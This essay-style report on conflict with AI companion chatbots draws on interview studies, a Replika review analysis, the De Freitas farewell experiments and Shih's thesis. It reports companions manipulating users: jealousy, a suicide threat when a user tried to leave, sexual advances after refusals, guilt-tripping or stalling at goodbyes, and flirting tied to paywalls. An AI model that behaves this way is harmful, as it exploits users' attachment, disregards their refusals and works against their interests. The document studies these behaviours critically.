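Most comments on Minion were favourable, which is common when the people who built a tool also conduct the interviews. One participant disliked apps that interrupt with a notice about broken rules, and was glad that Minion waited for a click. Another found it uncomfortable and even scary when a companion stubbornly stuck to its view. A third felt like a manipulator, which was unlike her in real relationships. The man who used Minion 61 times began to copy its phrases, and joked that it felt as if "two AIs are having a conversation".

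### What it means when the companion gives in

If Alex were human, his opinion about skirts would have come from something in his past, and it would also show in how he talked about his sister or his colleagues. If he gave it up after a dozen messages, Amy might well suspect that he only wanted to end the argument, and she would watch how he behaved before the next party. His agreement would still be worth something, because he would remember it and she could hold him to it.

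The persona that produced the companion's objection has not changed. Alex's agreement is only a line of text, like the promise of lasting love on Claude. If Amy started a new chat with him, he would probably object to the skirt again, and he would probably do the same with anyone else who tried the character.

Some of the methods that worked also make it doubtful that participants were persuading the characters. A participant whose task was to avoid kneeling before a princess wrote that someone of his position could stand while reporting to her, and she agreed at once. Another gained an advantage in an argument with a rich heir about open relationships by inventing evidence of the heir's crimes. A third, arguing with a conservative parent about a child's coming out, typed "six months later" in brackets to make the parent's change of heart more believable, skipping the time a human parent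 would have needed. The model treated these additions as facts of the story and continued from there.

People also agree insincerely, and many couples have the same argument repeatedly. But a couple can find out over time whether anything has changed, and they don't need one side to win. Under the Minion trial's criteria, a conflict would not have counted as settled if both sides changed their positions slightly or agreed to differ.

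A user can check whether a companion will repeat an offensive or harmful remark by opening a new chat and raising the subject again, which is much faster than finding out with a spouse. If the companion repeats the remark, editing its persona is more likely to help than another argument. If the remark still comes back after the edit, the cause is probably in the model, which only the provider can change.

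Many users don't want to fix a partner by editing him, though. Fan and colleagues found that participants wanted both to control the companion and to be its equal. One participant wanted the AI to follow their guidance, but also to understand and respect their choices as an equal would. These wishes conflict because the companion's agreement means less the more easily the user can produce it.

The same reasoning makes the insult somewhat less hurtful. A companion that calls its user worthless after months of affection has not been hiding contempt. The woman who had married her companion knew that an algorithm drove his behaviour, but she was still deeply hurt and even suspected that someone was controlling him behind the scenes. The companion's lack of intent can't have helped the user who had just been bullied much either, since the companion was repeating insults that people at school had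 meant.

### Who should do the correcting

The conclusion of the Minion paper's first version presented the tool as a prototype for others to develop and encouraged designers to combine expert and user strategies. The revised conclusion also warns against leaving safety work to users.

Fan and colleagues had already raised this worry in the interview study. They wrote that companies might use such methods to evade their own duty to reduce bias, and that people with more technical knowledge or emotional strength would benefit most. Long exposure to offensive replies might also make users stop noticing them. They suggest that, for some people, relying less on the companion may be better than trying to repair it.

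The warning is right, but it would be hard to take all of the work away from users. Some of the complaints that led to Minion were about companies filtering too much, including one from a user annoyed that their AI's replies kept disappearing. Tastes also differ. One interviewee who chose to chat with a playboy character didn't mind some prejudice from him and found it quite interesting. A filter can't determine from the remark alone whether it hurts the user or is part of a character they enjoy.

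Before any argument starts, a provider could still test published characters for slurs and contempt, tell users what a character is like before they grow attached to it, and let them rule out certain kinds of remark. It could also make a companion drop its role when the user is plainly upset. This might have helped the user who came to the companion after being bullied, whereas Minion would have offered four ways to continue the argument.

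## When the companion is jealous, presses for sex or resists a goodbye

The 21-year-old woman who wanted a filter for what Character.AI's bots say had good reason to. Her companion was based on a book character with a mental illness, but at first he seemed like a gentleman, and in one scene he took her to a playground and more or less proposed. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot. When she said she was going to wear a dress to a party, he told her to change because people would look at her. When she finally tried to break up with him, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

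She left him anyway. She told Chen and Hiniker that the threat had scared her a lot, although she knew he wasn't a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

Jealousy and threats over a breakup only make sense within a relationship, whereas an insult about someone's weight can come from a stranger. They also raise the suspicion that someone intended the companion to behave this way, because a user who stays to calm a jealous companion is still using the app.

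### Jealousy and quarrels that the companion starts

Another 21-year-old woman on Character.AI has a boyfriend as well as a companion. When she mentioned the boyfriend, her companion asked why she had another man. She started calling him "my boy best friend" instead, which got a slightly better response. When she travelled to her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person and not with him. One read, "I could be better". She found this very masculine and protective, and didn't much like it.

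People with jealous human partners also play down their friendships, but they usually have to do more than change their wording. This companion's only information about the boyfriend came from what she wrote, so she could pass him off as a friend by calling him one.

The 20-year-old woman on Maoxiang had a companion who needed constant reassurance. When she said good morning and told him she loved him, he would ask again and again whether she really did or was only there because he met some need of hers. She swore that she loved him, but he didn't believe her. In one role-play, he was a professor and she was a student trying to follow the lecture. He fixated on the male student sitting next to her and accused her of being unfaithful, and she had to explain herself over and over.

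Arguments could cost money for the 23-year-old woman on BIMOBIMO whose companion had once replied with a bare "Goodnight". Her companion would angrily block her, and she would have to win him back. In an argument she used up her free daily messages very quickly, "and then you have to pay for more".

Chen and Hiniker call this kind of behaviour a relationship-based deceptive pattern. They define such patterns as interface features that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The idea is older than AI companions. One early example, they say, is the dialog box that makes people feel they are disappointing someone by declining an offer.

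The definition fits the arguments on BIMOBIMO well. Wanting to make up after a fight helps keep couples together, and on BIMOBIMO it leads users to a paywall. The definition fits the suicide threat less well, because that companion lost his user and put her off AI partners altogether, which probably didn't help the product.

The researchers also write that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". But users can't tell whether a company wanted their companion to be jealous, so the interviews are evidence only of the behaviour and its effects.

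### Sexual pressure

The woman on Maoxiang also complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual. Even when she asked him a question, he would indulge his fantasies before teaching her anything. When they argued, he told her that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of his nature. The companion from the book behaved similarly. When he announced during a dinner scene that he couldn't control himself, his user told him to stop, and he apologised and then did it again.

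Other users want sexual content. A 24-year-old man in the same study picked the app Kindroid because it could make explicit images. The two women's problem was that saying no had no lasting effect.

*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), the largest study of this problem, draws on reviews of Replika in the Google Play Store. The researchers collected 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long ones, then used a program to pick out the negative reviews, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. The researchers read them all and removed 240 that were not, leaving 800.

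About 40% of the 800 were too short to show what had happened. The others often described more than one problem:

- In 177 reviews, the companion carried on after the user had objected, sometimes after several refusals.
- In 106, it sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked the user for photos.
- In 93, it flirted and then the app offered a paid subscription.
- In 85, the app's own controls failed. One user had chosen "brother" as the relationship type so that the companion wouldn't flirt, and it flirted anyway.
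- In 79, the sexual talk began very early. One user was offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message because the companion had "missed" them.
- In 23, a role-play turned sexual in a way that made the user uncomfortable.

Many reviewers were disgusted or angry, and some were frightened. In 111 reviews, users worried about their privacy or about children using the app. Some companions claimed to be watching through the phone's camera, which the researchers attributed to the model making things up. One reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after a companion said it would chase them. Thirty-nine reviewers were disappointed because they had wanted a friend, and 24 had come for support but got sexual remarks. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors, and they expressed disgust more often than fear.

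The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews collected, and the monthly share never rose above 3%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers discarded a third of the reviews for their length and didn't check most of those GPT-3.5 hadn't flagged. We can't tell from reviews, or from the forum posts about Replika, what share of users had the experience.

Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies. They peaked that December, when male avatars began to send erotic selfies, as female ones already could. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023. The restrictions that devastated Travis Butterworth were presumably a relief to people who had only wanted someone to talk to.

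A refusal may fail because the half-finished seduction is still in the chat for the model to continue. For the same reason, a companion can repeat an insult after its user has rewritten its persona. In a lot of romantic fiction, the hero also tries again after hearing "no". Replikas of those years easily lost track of a conversation, whereas a man who keeps going after several refusals has normally understood them, which is a large part of why he is so threatening.

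### What happens when users say goodbye

The 21-year-old woman who put her phone in a drawer to get away from her Replika companion decided to delete the app after an exam. The companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged in again several years later for Chen and Hiniker's study, the companion told her it had missed her.

People often say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, which they don't do with a shopping app. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas, who also studied the reaction to Replika's update, says that a company that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment.

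De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined three collections of conversations between people and chatbots and found that between 11% and 23% of the conversations contained a goodbye. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some very long ones.

They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. The phrase "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's summary is misleading, because the farewells were scripted and only the companions' replies were real.

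Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant for mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies at all. The average without Flourish is 37%, and with it 31%. (Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, a figure the revised paper no longer uses.)

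The replies used six tactics. To test whether they work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these messages and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

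| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply | Messages sent after it | Wish to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Holds the user back ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
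| Says it is too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. All five messages the researchers tested kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline finding is that manipulation increased engagement up to 14 times. That is true of the number of messages people sent, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it was, because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The most effective message kept people on the app less than a minute and a half longer.

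Part of that gain is just how conversation works, because when someone says they have one more thing to tell you, you ask what it is. The participants had also been told to say goodbye, so they may not have had anywhere else to be. People leaving for work might stay less, and people who love their companion might stay much more. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, but neither is much like a year-long relationship.

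Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five messages, but not why they stayed longer. Many of the angry replies were probably quick protests, such as one participant's "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained none of the effects, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they thought the message was meant to manipulate them.

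The last column of the table shows that messages claiming hurt or holding the user back make people want to quit. That should worry companies, and it gives a sensible one a reason to remove such messages. Users should worry about the hint, which kept people longest but made them no keener to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so market pressure won't remove it.

### Four possible causes

De Freitas and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the behaviour arises. It could come from the persona, the fiction the model has learned from, training that rewards engagement, or a decision by the company. More than one of these can contribute to the behaviour in the same companion.

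The persona most likely explains the possessiveness of the companion from the book, since another user had based him on a character with a mental illness and the model then wrote what such a character might say. Researchers could test this by giving the same description to several other models and a rewritten one to the original model. If the other models also become possessive and the original model stops, the persona is responsible. But a persona written by another user can't explain the farewell tests, where 31% of the replies were manipulative even though the researchers created a new Replika profile for each conversation.

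Models learn to promise eternal love from love stories, and in many of those stories jealousy proves love and nobody lets the heroine leave. In one reply from the farewell tests, the companion grabbed the user by the arm, with the action written between asterisks as in online role-play. A product manager is unlikely to have drafted that. The jealous professor on Maoxiang could likewise have come from campus romances. To test this explanation, someone could take an openly published model that no companion company has trained, give it a plain romantic persona, and say goodbye to it a few hundred times. If it resists the goodbye as often as the commercial apps do, fiction and ordinary training are enough to produce the behaviour.

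In Chen and Hiniker's study, the 24-year-old man who disliked being reminded that his ChatGPT companion was an AI once told her he was tired of studying and asked how she was. She said this made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her when his life got better, and he ended up asking about her worries. OpenAI probably didn't want this, given its policy on emotional closeness.

Training could make a companion resist goodbyes without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains its model to prefer replies that get users to write more. A hint that there is one more thing to say draws an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 for a polite goodbye, so the training would favour the hint. The best evidence that this had happened would be the company's records of what it rewarded, together with a comparison of the model before and after that training.

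By August 2021, Replika ran on a model that Luka had adjusted using feedback from users. Namvarpour and colleagues think the move to this less constrained model may have contributed to the rise in complaints. They cite research that Replika's main users are young men, a group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If such users rewarded flirting, the model would have learned to flirt with everyone. But the replies people rate highly aren't necessarily the ones that keep them online, and the mix of tactics in the farewell tests doesn't look like the result of efficient training for engagement, since the hint works best but made up only 16% of the manipulative replies.

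Deliberate design is easiest to show where the companion does something that a language model can't do by itself. A model can write that it has a picture for the user, but somebody at the company has to build the feature that blurs the picture and opens a payment screen when the user taps on it. Somebody also decided that Character.AI would send notifications and that BIMOBIMO would limit free messages, though the jealous words and the quarrels may have come from the model. One could test whether BIMOBIMO's quarrels are also deliberate by checking whether they become more frequent as users approach their daily limit, and whether paying subscribers have fewer of them. The company could do this easily, and outsiders could do it with enough volunteers' chat logs.

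De Freitas and colleagues say Flourish's clean record supports the view that a company's intentions affect how its app behaves. This is plausible, but Flourish differs from the others in more than its purpose. It offers a wellness buddy, whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers chatted with popular characters, many of whom were presumably written to be dramatic. How the apps make money doesn't neatly explain the pattern either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but among the five apps other than Flourish, two of these three had the highest rates and the third had the lowest.

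A company could also benefit from possessive characters without creating any. If an app lists its most popular characters first, and jealous characters keep people chatting, users will keep meeting jealous ones. An investigator would find a popularity ranking but no instruction to make characters jealous.

### How a jealous companion differs from a jealous person

If a boyfriend had told the woman on Character.AI to change her dress, a friend might have recognised the start of a familiar pattern in which a man criticises her clothes, then her friends, and finally threatens to hurt himself if she leaves. The companion said much the same things in much the same order. A man like that is usually afraid of losing her or wants to control her, and either motive outlasts the conversation. Nobody knows of any fear in the companion that its words could express. The model wrote them because they suited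 the character and the scene.

A companion also can't carry out its threats as a person can. Someone who says he will kill himself may do it, so whoever he tells has to take it seriously, even if he has said it before. If the companion's user closes the app, there is no one on the other side who could be harmed. A woman whose husband stands in the doorway may be in danger, but a companion that writes "No, you're not going" can't block the door, and in the experiment the button to end the conversation worked as usual.

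Unlike a husband's jealousy, a companion's may make money for its provider, since users may pay for the messages they send during an argument. A wife can also try to reassure a jealous husband or persuade him to get help, but reassuring a companion won't change its persona or training and may prolong the jealous scene.

Namvarpour and colleagues make a similar comparison for sexual harassment. They point out that the chatbot has no intention to humiliate anyone, that it is less clear whom to hold responsible, and that one system can harass thousands of people at once. They still define harassment by an AI through its effects, as unwanted sexual behaviour that creates a hostile environment, crosses a user's boundaries or causes distress. If the definition required intent, on the grounds that harassment needs a harasser, the people in these reviews, including several who were describing children,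 would have no word for what happened to them.

### Why users were still frightened or felt responsible

The woman who left the companion from the book said she was afraid because, although he wasn't real, suicide is not "a light topic" and reading about it can be distressing whoever brings it up. A threat can also bring back memories of an earlier one. In a Reddit discussion of the farewell experiment, one participant wrote that the message reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

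Some fears were about the device. A phone has a camera and can often track its owner's location, so a companion's claim to be watching could be true. The user has no simple way to check, and being told that models make things up may not be very reassuring in the middle of the night.

Feeling responsible doesn't seem to require believing that the companion is conscious. In the farewell experiment, participants were paid and had met Jessie only 15 minutes before they said goodbye. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, but 43% were polite about it. Among those whom Jessie had begged to stay, 54% were polite. One person assured her that she had been "more than enough", and another, whom she had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

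In longer relationships, people come to care about the companion as well as being polite to it. The woman on Maoxiang thought her companion might need company more than she did, because his sense of time came almost entirely from their conversations and he could feel alive only while they talked. But the model isn't writing anything to her between her messages, and nothing suggests that it is waiting. She had some doubts herself, as she suspected that his unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a paper in which De Freitas analyses companions as targets of both attachment and caregiving. That would explain why a needy companion can be so hard to leave, since people find it much harder to walk away from someone who depends on them than from a bad product.

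### What companies and regulators have done

In January 2025, three American campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate Replika. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that they accused the app of sending blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the paid version, and of suggesting upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments. These are allegations, but reviewers on Google Play had described the same images well before the complaint. The groups also accused Replika of deliberately fostering emotional dependence, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, which puts the complaint at 67 pages.

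Replika didn't answer Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had responded to some earlier criticisms of the app by saying that a company can't account for "every single possible thing that people say in chat" and that the technology had improved a great deal. This is a fair defence of a strange remark by a model, but it doesn't cover a blurred picture that users have to pay to see.

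The Commission has handled a similar case. Chen and Hiniker note that it took action against Match Group, a dating company that had used notices about fake love interests to sell subscriptions, and that the company is now under a permanent order restricting deceptive advertising. The regulator could show that those love interests were fake, but it would be harder to show that a companion's "I've missed you" is deceptive, because the user knows she is talking to an AI and may have paid to hear it.

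Italy fined Luka 5 million euros for processing users' data without a legal basis and for having no system to check ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). A company could fix both problems and still have a companion that begs users to stay.

American states have regulated companion chatbots faster than the federal government. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. The common themes it lists are telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not posing as a licensed professional, but it doesn't list pressure on adults who want to leave.

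New York's new law for under-18s comes closest. It restricts twelve kinds of companion feature, including simulated emotions. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a memo by the bill's sponsor about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, making the users feel guilty so that they stay longer. The four women whose companions were jealous or picked fights were all between 20 and 23, so the law wasn't written for them. But Brinsa notes that every user gets the child's version until they prove they are an adult, so a New Yorker who is tired of reassuring her companion may be able to get a calmer one by not verifying her age.

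## A staged quarrel: do people argue with an AI as they do with a partner?

A woman who spends her evenings reassuring a jealous AI companion might do the same for a jealous boyfriend, or she might leave him. Interviews about AI companions seldom show which, because they include little about how the same person quarrels with people. *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy* (Shih, 2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, compared the two kinds of quarrel directly.

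Participants chatted every day for a week with an AI romantic partner that had one of four styles of handling conflict. On the seventh day, the partner started a scripted quarrel. Shih combined questionnaires with the conversation logs and interviews.

The university is keeping the full text closed until 9 July 2027, so only the abstract and the table of contents are public. They describe the study's design and the direction of its main findings, but do not give the number of participants, their scores, the size of any change, or the words that started the quarrel.

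### A questionnaire about quarrels

Shih used the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory before and after the week. The psychologist Lawrence Kurdek published it in 1994 after testing it on 333 gay, lesbian and married couples. People rate how often they do certain things in an argument, and their answers are sorted into four styles.

Trifan, Meeus and Branje (2024), in *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships*, used a 20-item version of the inventory, with five items for each style. Dutch adolescents, their families and friends, and later their romantic partners answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The last column shows how the young couples' average answer varied from item to item.

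| Style | Sample item | Average answers of young couples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive problem solving | "Sitting down and discussing the differences of opinion" | 3.60 to 3.95 |
| Conflict engagement | "Throwing insults and digs" | 1.20 to 2.10 |
| Withdrawal | "Tuning the other person out" | 1.73 to 2.42 |
| Compliance | "Not defending my position" | 1.59 to 2.49 |

Young couples say they discuss their differences fairly often and rarely insult each other. People probably describe themselves a little too favorably. In Kurdek's original inventory, each partner also rated the other, which partly checked for this bias, but an AI companion's ratings of its user would not.

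Some items also mean something different when the partner is an AI. For withdrawal, *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* quotes the inventory item "remaining silent for long periods of time". A husband notices the silence and may suffer from it, but an AI companion's model receives nothing until the user writes again, so a user's silence can't punish it even if she means it to.

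### What carried over from human relationships

Shih found that people partly carried their conflict styles over to the AI but made slightly less constructive effort with it. Shih calls this "script dilution", meaning that people keep their usual ways of arguing but use them less intensely.

People can keep their conflict styles with an AI and still make less effort than they do with people. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl score 4.5, 4.0 and 3.0 for positive problem solving with people, and 4.2, 3.7 and 2.7 with the AI. Ann is still the most constructive and Carl the least, but all three score lower with the AI. In Shih's study the match was only partial, so some people presumably ranked differently with the AI than with people.

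The abstract does not give the results for insults, withdrawal or giving in, which affect how we should interpret the decline in negotiation. If people also insulted the AI less, they probably just cared less about the quarrel. If they insulted it more, they treated it worse than they would treat a person. The word "dilution" suggests the first, but we would need the scores to be sure.

Many participants thought of their partner as "just AI" during the quarrel, so when it misunderstood them, they saw this as a technical limitation rather than a real injury. This would explain the lower effort well, since few people try to compromise when they think the problem is a technical fault.

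However, the partner was also new. The first questionnaire covered conflicts with people, which may go back years, and the second covered conflicts with a partner of one week. Most people would probably put less effort into a quarrel with a human they had met online a week earlier. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same chat partner and telling half of them that it was human.

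*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports an experiment that varied the label in this way, although its participants were getting acquainted rather than quarrelling. People who believed they were talking to an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to it, though they still formed some bond. The label alone can therefore reduce effort, which makes Shih's interpretation more believable.

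Dropouts may also have skewed the results. A heading in the thesis mentions "differential completion" across the AI's conflict styles, so people with some kinds of partner were more likely to finish the study than people with others. Walking out is one of the strongest responses to conflict in a human relationship, but anyone who walked out of this study is missing from the final questionnaire. If the people least willing to put up with an unpleasant partner quit, the scores of those who stayed would make the conflict look milder than it was.

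### Four differences from a human quarrel

Shih argues that four features of the relationship change what conflict is like: lower stakes, contested meaning, displaced accountability and an uneven experience of time. The abstract gives no examples, but other studies do.

The easiest difference to recognise is that people have much less to lose in an argument with an AI companion. A man who goes too far in an argument with his wife may lose her, and perhaps his home and some of his friends. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a user called Sabrina liked having "everything on my terms without having to really worry about the other person". Having less to lose could make someone more honest in an argument, or ruder, and it removes one of the main reasons to compromise.

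Some users have more at stake, though. The woman who quarrelled with her Claude companion over his refusals also relied on him to help her keep taking her medication. Some users also worry about the companion. In Lee and colleagues' survey of 43 people, the 28 who answered questions about what their companion was capable of were more inclined to believe that others could wrong it than that it could wrong others. In an argument, someone who believes that a companion can be wronged but can't wrong others could think they owe it an apology, but not that it owes them one.

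Shih uses "contested meaning" to say that it is hard to settle what the conflict was. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees used to ask his AI partner whether he should quit his job. It kept failing to understand what he needed, and he compared the experience to "playing the lute to a cow", a Chinese idiom for wasting fine words on a listener who can't appreciate them. He blamed a "disparity in values", which would make the conflict a disagreement. But the model may have been giving generic career advice, in which case it wasn't disagreeing with him. A man whose wife gives him unhelpful advice may also wonder whether she disagrees or wasn't listening, but he can ask her and learn something from the answer.

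Displaced accountability means blaming someone or something other than the partner. A woman in the study *A Life of Its Own* felt hurt when her companion failed to understand or remember her, although she regarded these failures as engineering problems. "He himself isn't like that", she said. People defend each other in similar words, for instance by saying that a husband is unkind only when drunk. But the husband still has to answer for what he said, whereas people dispute whether anyone answers for the companion. Her case also shows that blaming the technology doesn't necessarily stop the hurt. Another user in the study found that bugs affected her mood a little but not the relationship.

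The uneven experience of time is probably the strangest of the four. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes a woman who dealt with a conversation by "erasing the mention" of it from her companion's memory, so that only she could remember it. Even without deletions, a companion can't cool off. When a couple goes to bed angry, both have the night to calm down and think it over. A companion's user may wake up sorry, but last night's angry messages are still the latest text in the context window, and the model continues from there.

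Two of the four differences, displaced accountability and the uneven experience of time, follow from how companies build AI companions, so they should still be present after ten years together. The other two, how much is at stake and what a quarrel means, depend much more on the user and may change as a relationship grows. A study of new partners is therefore better evidence for the first two. The abstract presents all four as an interpretation of the findings, not as measured effects.

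### How doubt changes what a quarrel is about

Zhang and Xie interviewed people who had chosen their own AI about their doubts. The interviewees had used chatbots for an average of six months, with a range of two weeks to 30 months. The researchers distinguish uncertainty about what the AI is, about the platform behind it, and about the norms of such a relationship. Each kind of uncertainty can change what a quarrel is about.

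Lovers often ask each other "do you really love me?" as a question about feelings. One interviewee asked her ChatGPT companion a similar question, but hers was about software. She asked why it was so determined to say that it had chosen her, when it was surely required to execute code, and no answer from the companion could settle the question.

Several interviewees also suspected that they were talking to themselves. Their AI agreed with them so readily that one compared it to looking in a mirror. This makes it hard to quarrel, because the AI takes the user's side even against itself. If it does disagree, the user may still wonder whether they prompted the disagreement.

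When users distrust the platform, the quarrel shifts towards the company. After only a few sentences, an AI "girlfriend" told one interviewee that she was very attracted to them and wanted to take the next step. The interviewee concluded that the app was designed to deepen the attachment quickly and sell a subscription. People who suspect a human partner of being after their money doubt the partner's own motives, whereas a user can feel manipulated and still believe that the AI girlfriend means no harm.

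The same person had a companion on ChatGPT whose replies the system sometimes blocked. They said that if she were a real girlfriend, it would be as if she "just disappears out of nowhere". They attributed the disappearances to the system, but still became uneasy about confiding in her.

Doubts about norms concern whether the user has any right to complain. When a human couple argues about whether one of them broke a promise to be faithful, both know roughly what such a promise means. The woman who was hurt on her role-played date first had to work out whether loyalty applied to an AI.

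Another woman, who had both a boyfriend and an AI partner, at first found the arrangement confusing. She decided it was fine because her boyfriend gave her tangible support and the AI gave her emotional support. Most couples would have to negotiate this, but she didn't have to negotiate it with the AI.

Embarrassment adds to the difficulty. The man who compared his AI to a cow sometimes wondered why he was chatting with it when he had friends. Many people get through a quarrel with a partner by asking a friend whether they are right to be angry, but someone who is ashamed of the relationship may find that hard to do.

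### What users did about their doubts

Zhang and Xie found four ways of coping, and negotiating with the partner plays a small part in them.

Some people looked for information. When the system blocked one interviewee's chat, they searched online for the reason and learned to cut down their own replies, which helped. Asking strangers for advice works better for problems with a companion than with a spouse. A wife can ask other women about husbands in general, but they aren't married to hers, whereas many companions run on the same model, so other users may have had the same problem.

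Others avoided certain topics. The man with career worries asked his AI different questions about work and stopped asking whether to quit. Another interviewee worked out which sexual topics triggered the platform's restrictions and avoided them. Avoiding a subject in a marriage can leave both people resentful, but with an AI companion only the user loses something, because they have one less thing to talk about.

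A third group changed their expectations. One woman said of the technology's limits that "our journey ahead is long, so I need to be patient". Another, whose relationship with ChatGPT had grown from acquaintance to friendship to romance, "downgraded" it to a friend after a technical failure. Both saw the trouble as technical, much like Shih's participants, but one stayed committed and the other stepped back, so thinking of a partner as "just AI" can support patience as well as indifference.

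When nothing else worked, people left. One woman had created a shy male character on the Chinese app Xingye as a platonic friend. His tone became increasingly flirtatious after the platform changed its policies, and she felt she had lost "a once real relationship". Another woman gave up on AI partners after her last one broke down, because she was tired of training new ones. A new companion can also be nearly the same as the old one, since it may run on the same model.

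These ways of coping suggest another possible explanation for script dilution. A questionnaire written for couples has items on discussion and compromise, but none on reading a forum or rewriting a persona. If someone spends an hour after a quarrel adjusting her companion's instructions, she is working hard on the relationship, but this would hardly affect her score. Shih's participants may not have had any settings to adjust, but among long-term users, a low score for constructive effort could partly mean that they put their effort into adjusting the software.

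### Whether long-term users argue differently

Shih's design probably lowered the stakes, because the participants had an assigned partner and the study lasted a week. They had little shared history to lose, and anyone who disliked the partner could wait for the study to end.

Lee and colleagues surveyed people with much more to lose, whose relationships had lasted ten months on average and who rated their satisfaction at 18 out of a possible 21. Resolving disagreements helped deepen these relationships. Several people used the ordinary social rules of respect, negotiation and praise to change how a companion behaved, which is close to what the inventory calls positive problem solving.

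However, the "just AI" explanation doesn't disappear with time. One interviewee said there were many glitches "that I can just excuse because he's a digital entity". In Shih's study this kind of thought went with lower effort, but here it seems to have protected the relationship by giving the user a reason to forgive.

We can't conclude from this that quarrels bring people and companions closer, because people who leave over a quarrel seldom appear in companion communities. *A Life of Its Own* includes a woman who stopped trying to repair her companion once it no longer resembled the personality she had known. She was disappointed, and other commitments limited her time.

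Ordinary companions may also respond to anger differently from Shih's. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed users' chats with companions and found that the companions' replies became angrier after users became angrier and, to an even greater degree, more joyful after joyful messages. Shih's partners had a style assigned in advance. A heading in the thesis describes the AI's influence as "structural rather than directly reciprocal", which presumably means that participants didn't simply answer the AI in its own style. Differences between people could therefore show up more strongly on an app that mirrors its user than they did in a week with an assigned style.

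A fairer comparison would follow people who have both a human partner and an AI companion of their own. They could fill in the inventory after each real quarrel for several months, with an extra section on settings and forums. Such people exist, since at least five of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees had a human partner. They may be unusual in other ways, but researchers would compare each person's quarrels with both partners over the same period, and nobody would have to stage a quarrel.

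### Experiments on apology and disagreement

Other experiments have studied apologies and disagreement separately, mostly with chatbots that are not companions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user disputes something the model wrote. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those replies kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology.

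A model can be right to keep its claim, since users are sometimes wrong, but an apology was a poor sign that it had changed its position. Apologies became more common as users pushed harder, from 22.5% of replies after a mild challenge to 42.4% after a strong one. A user who gets angry with a companion may therefore get more apologies even if it hasn't changed its position. People also apologise to calm someone down, but they usually know whether they still disagree, and the disagreement tends to surface later.

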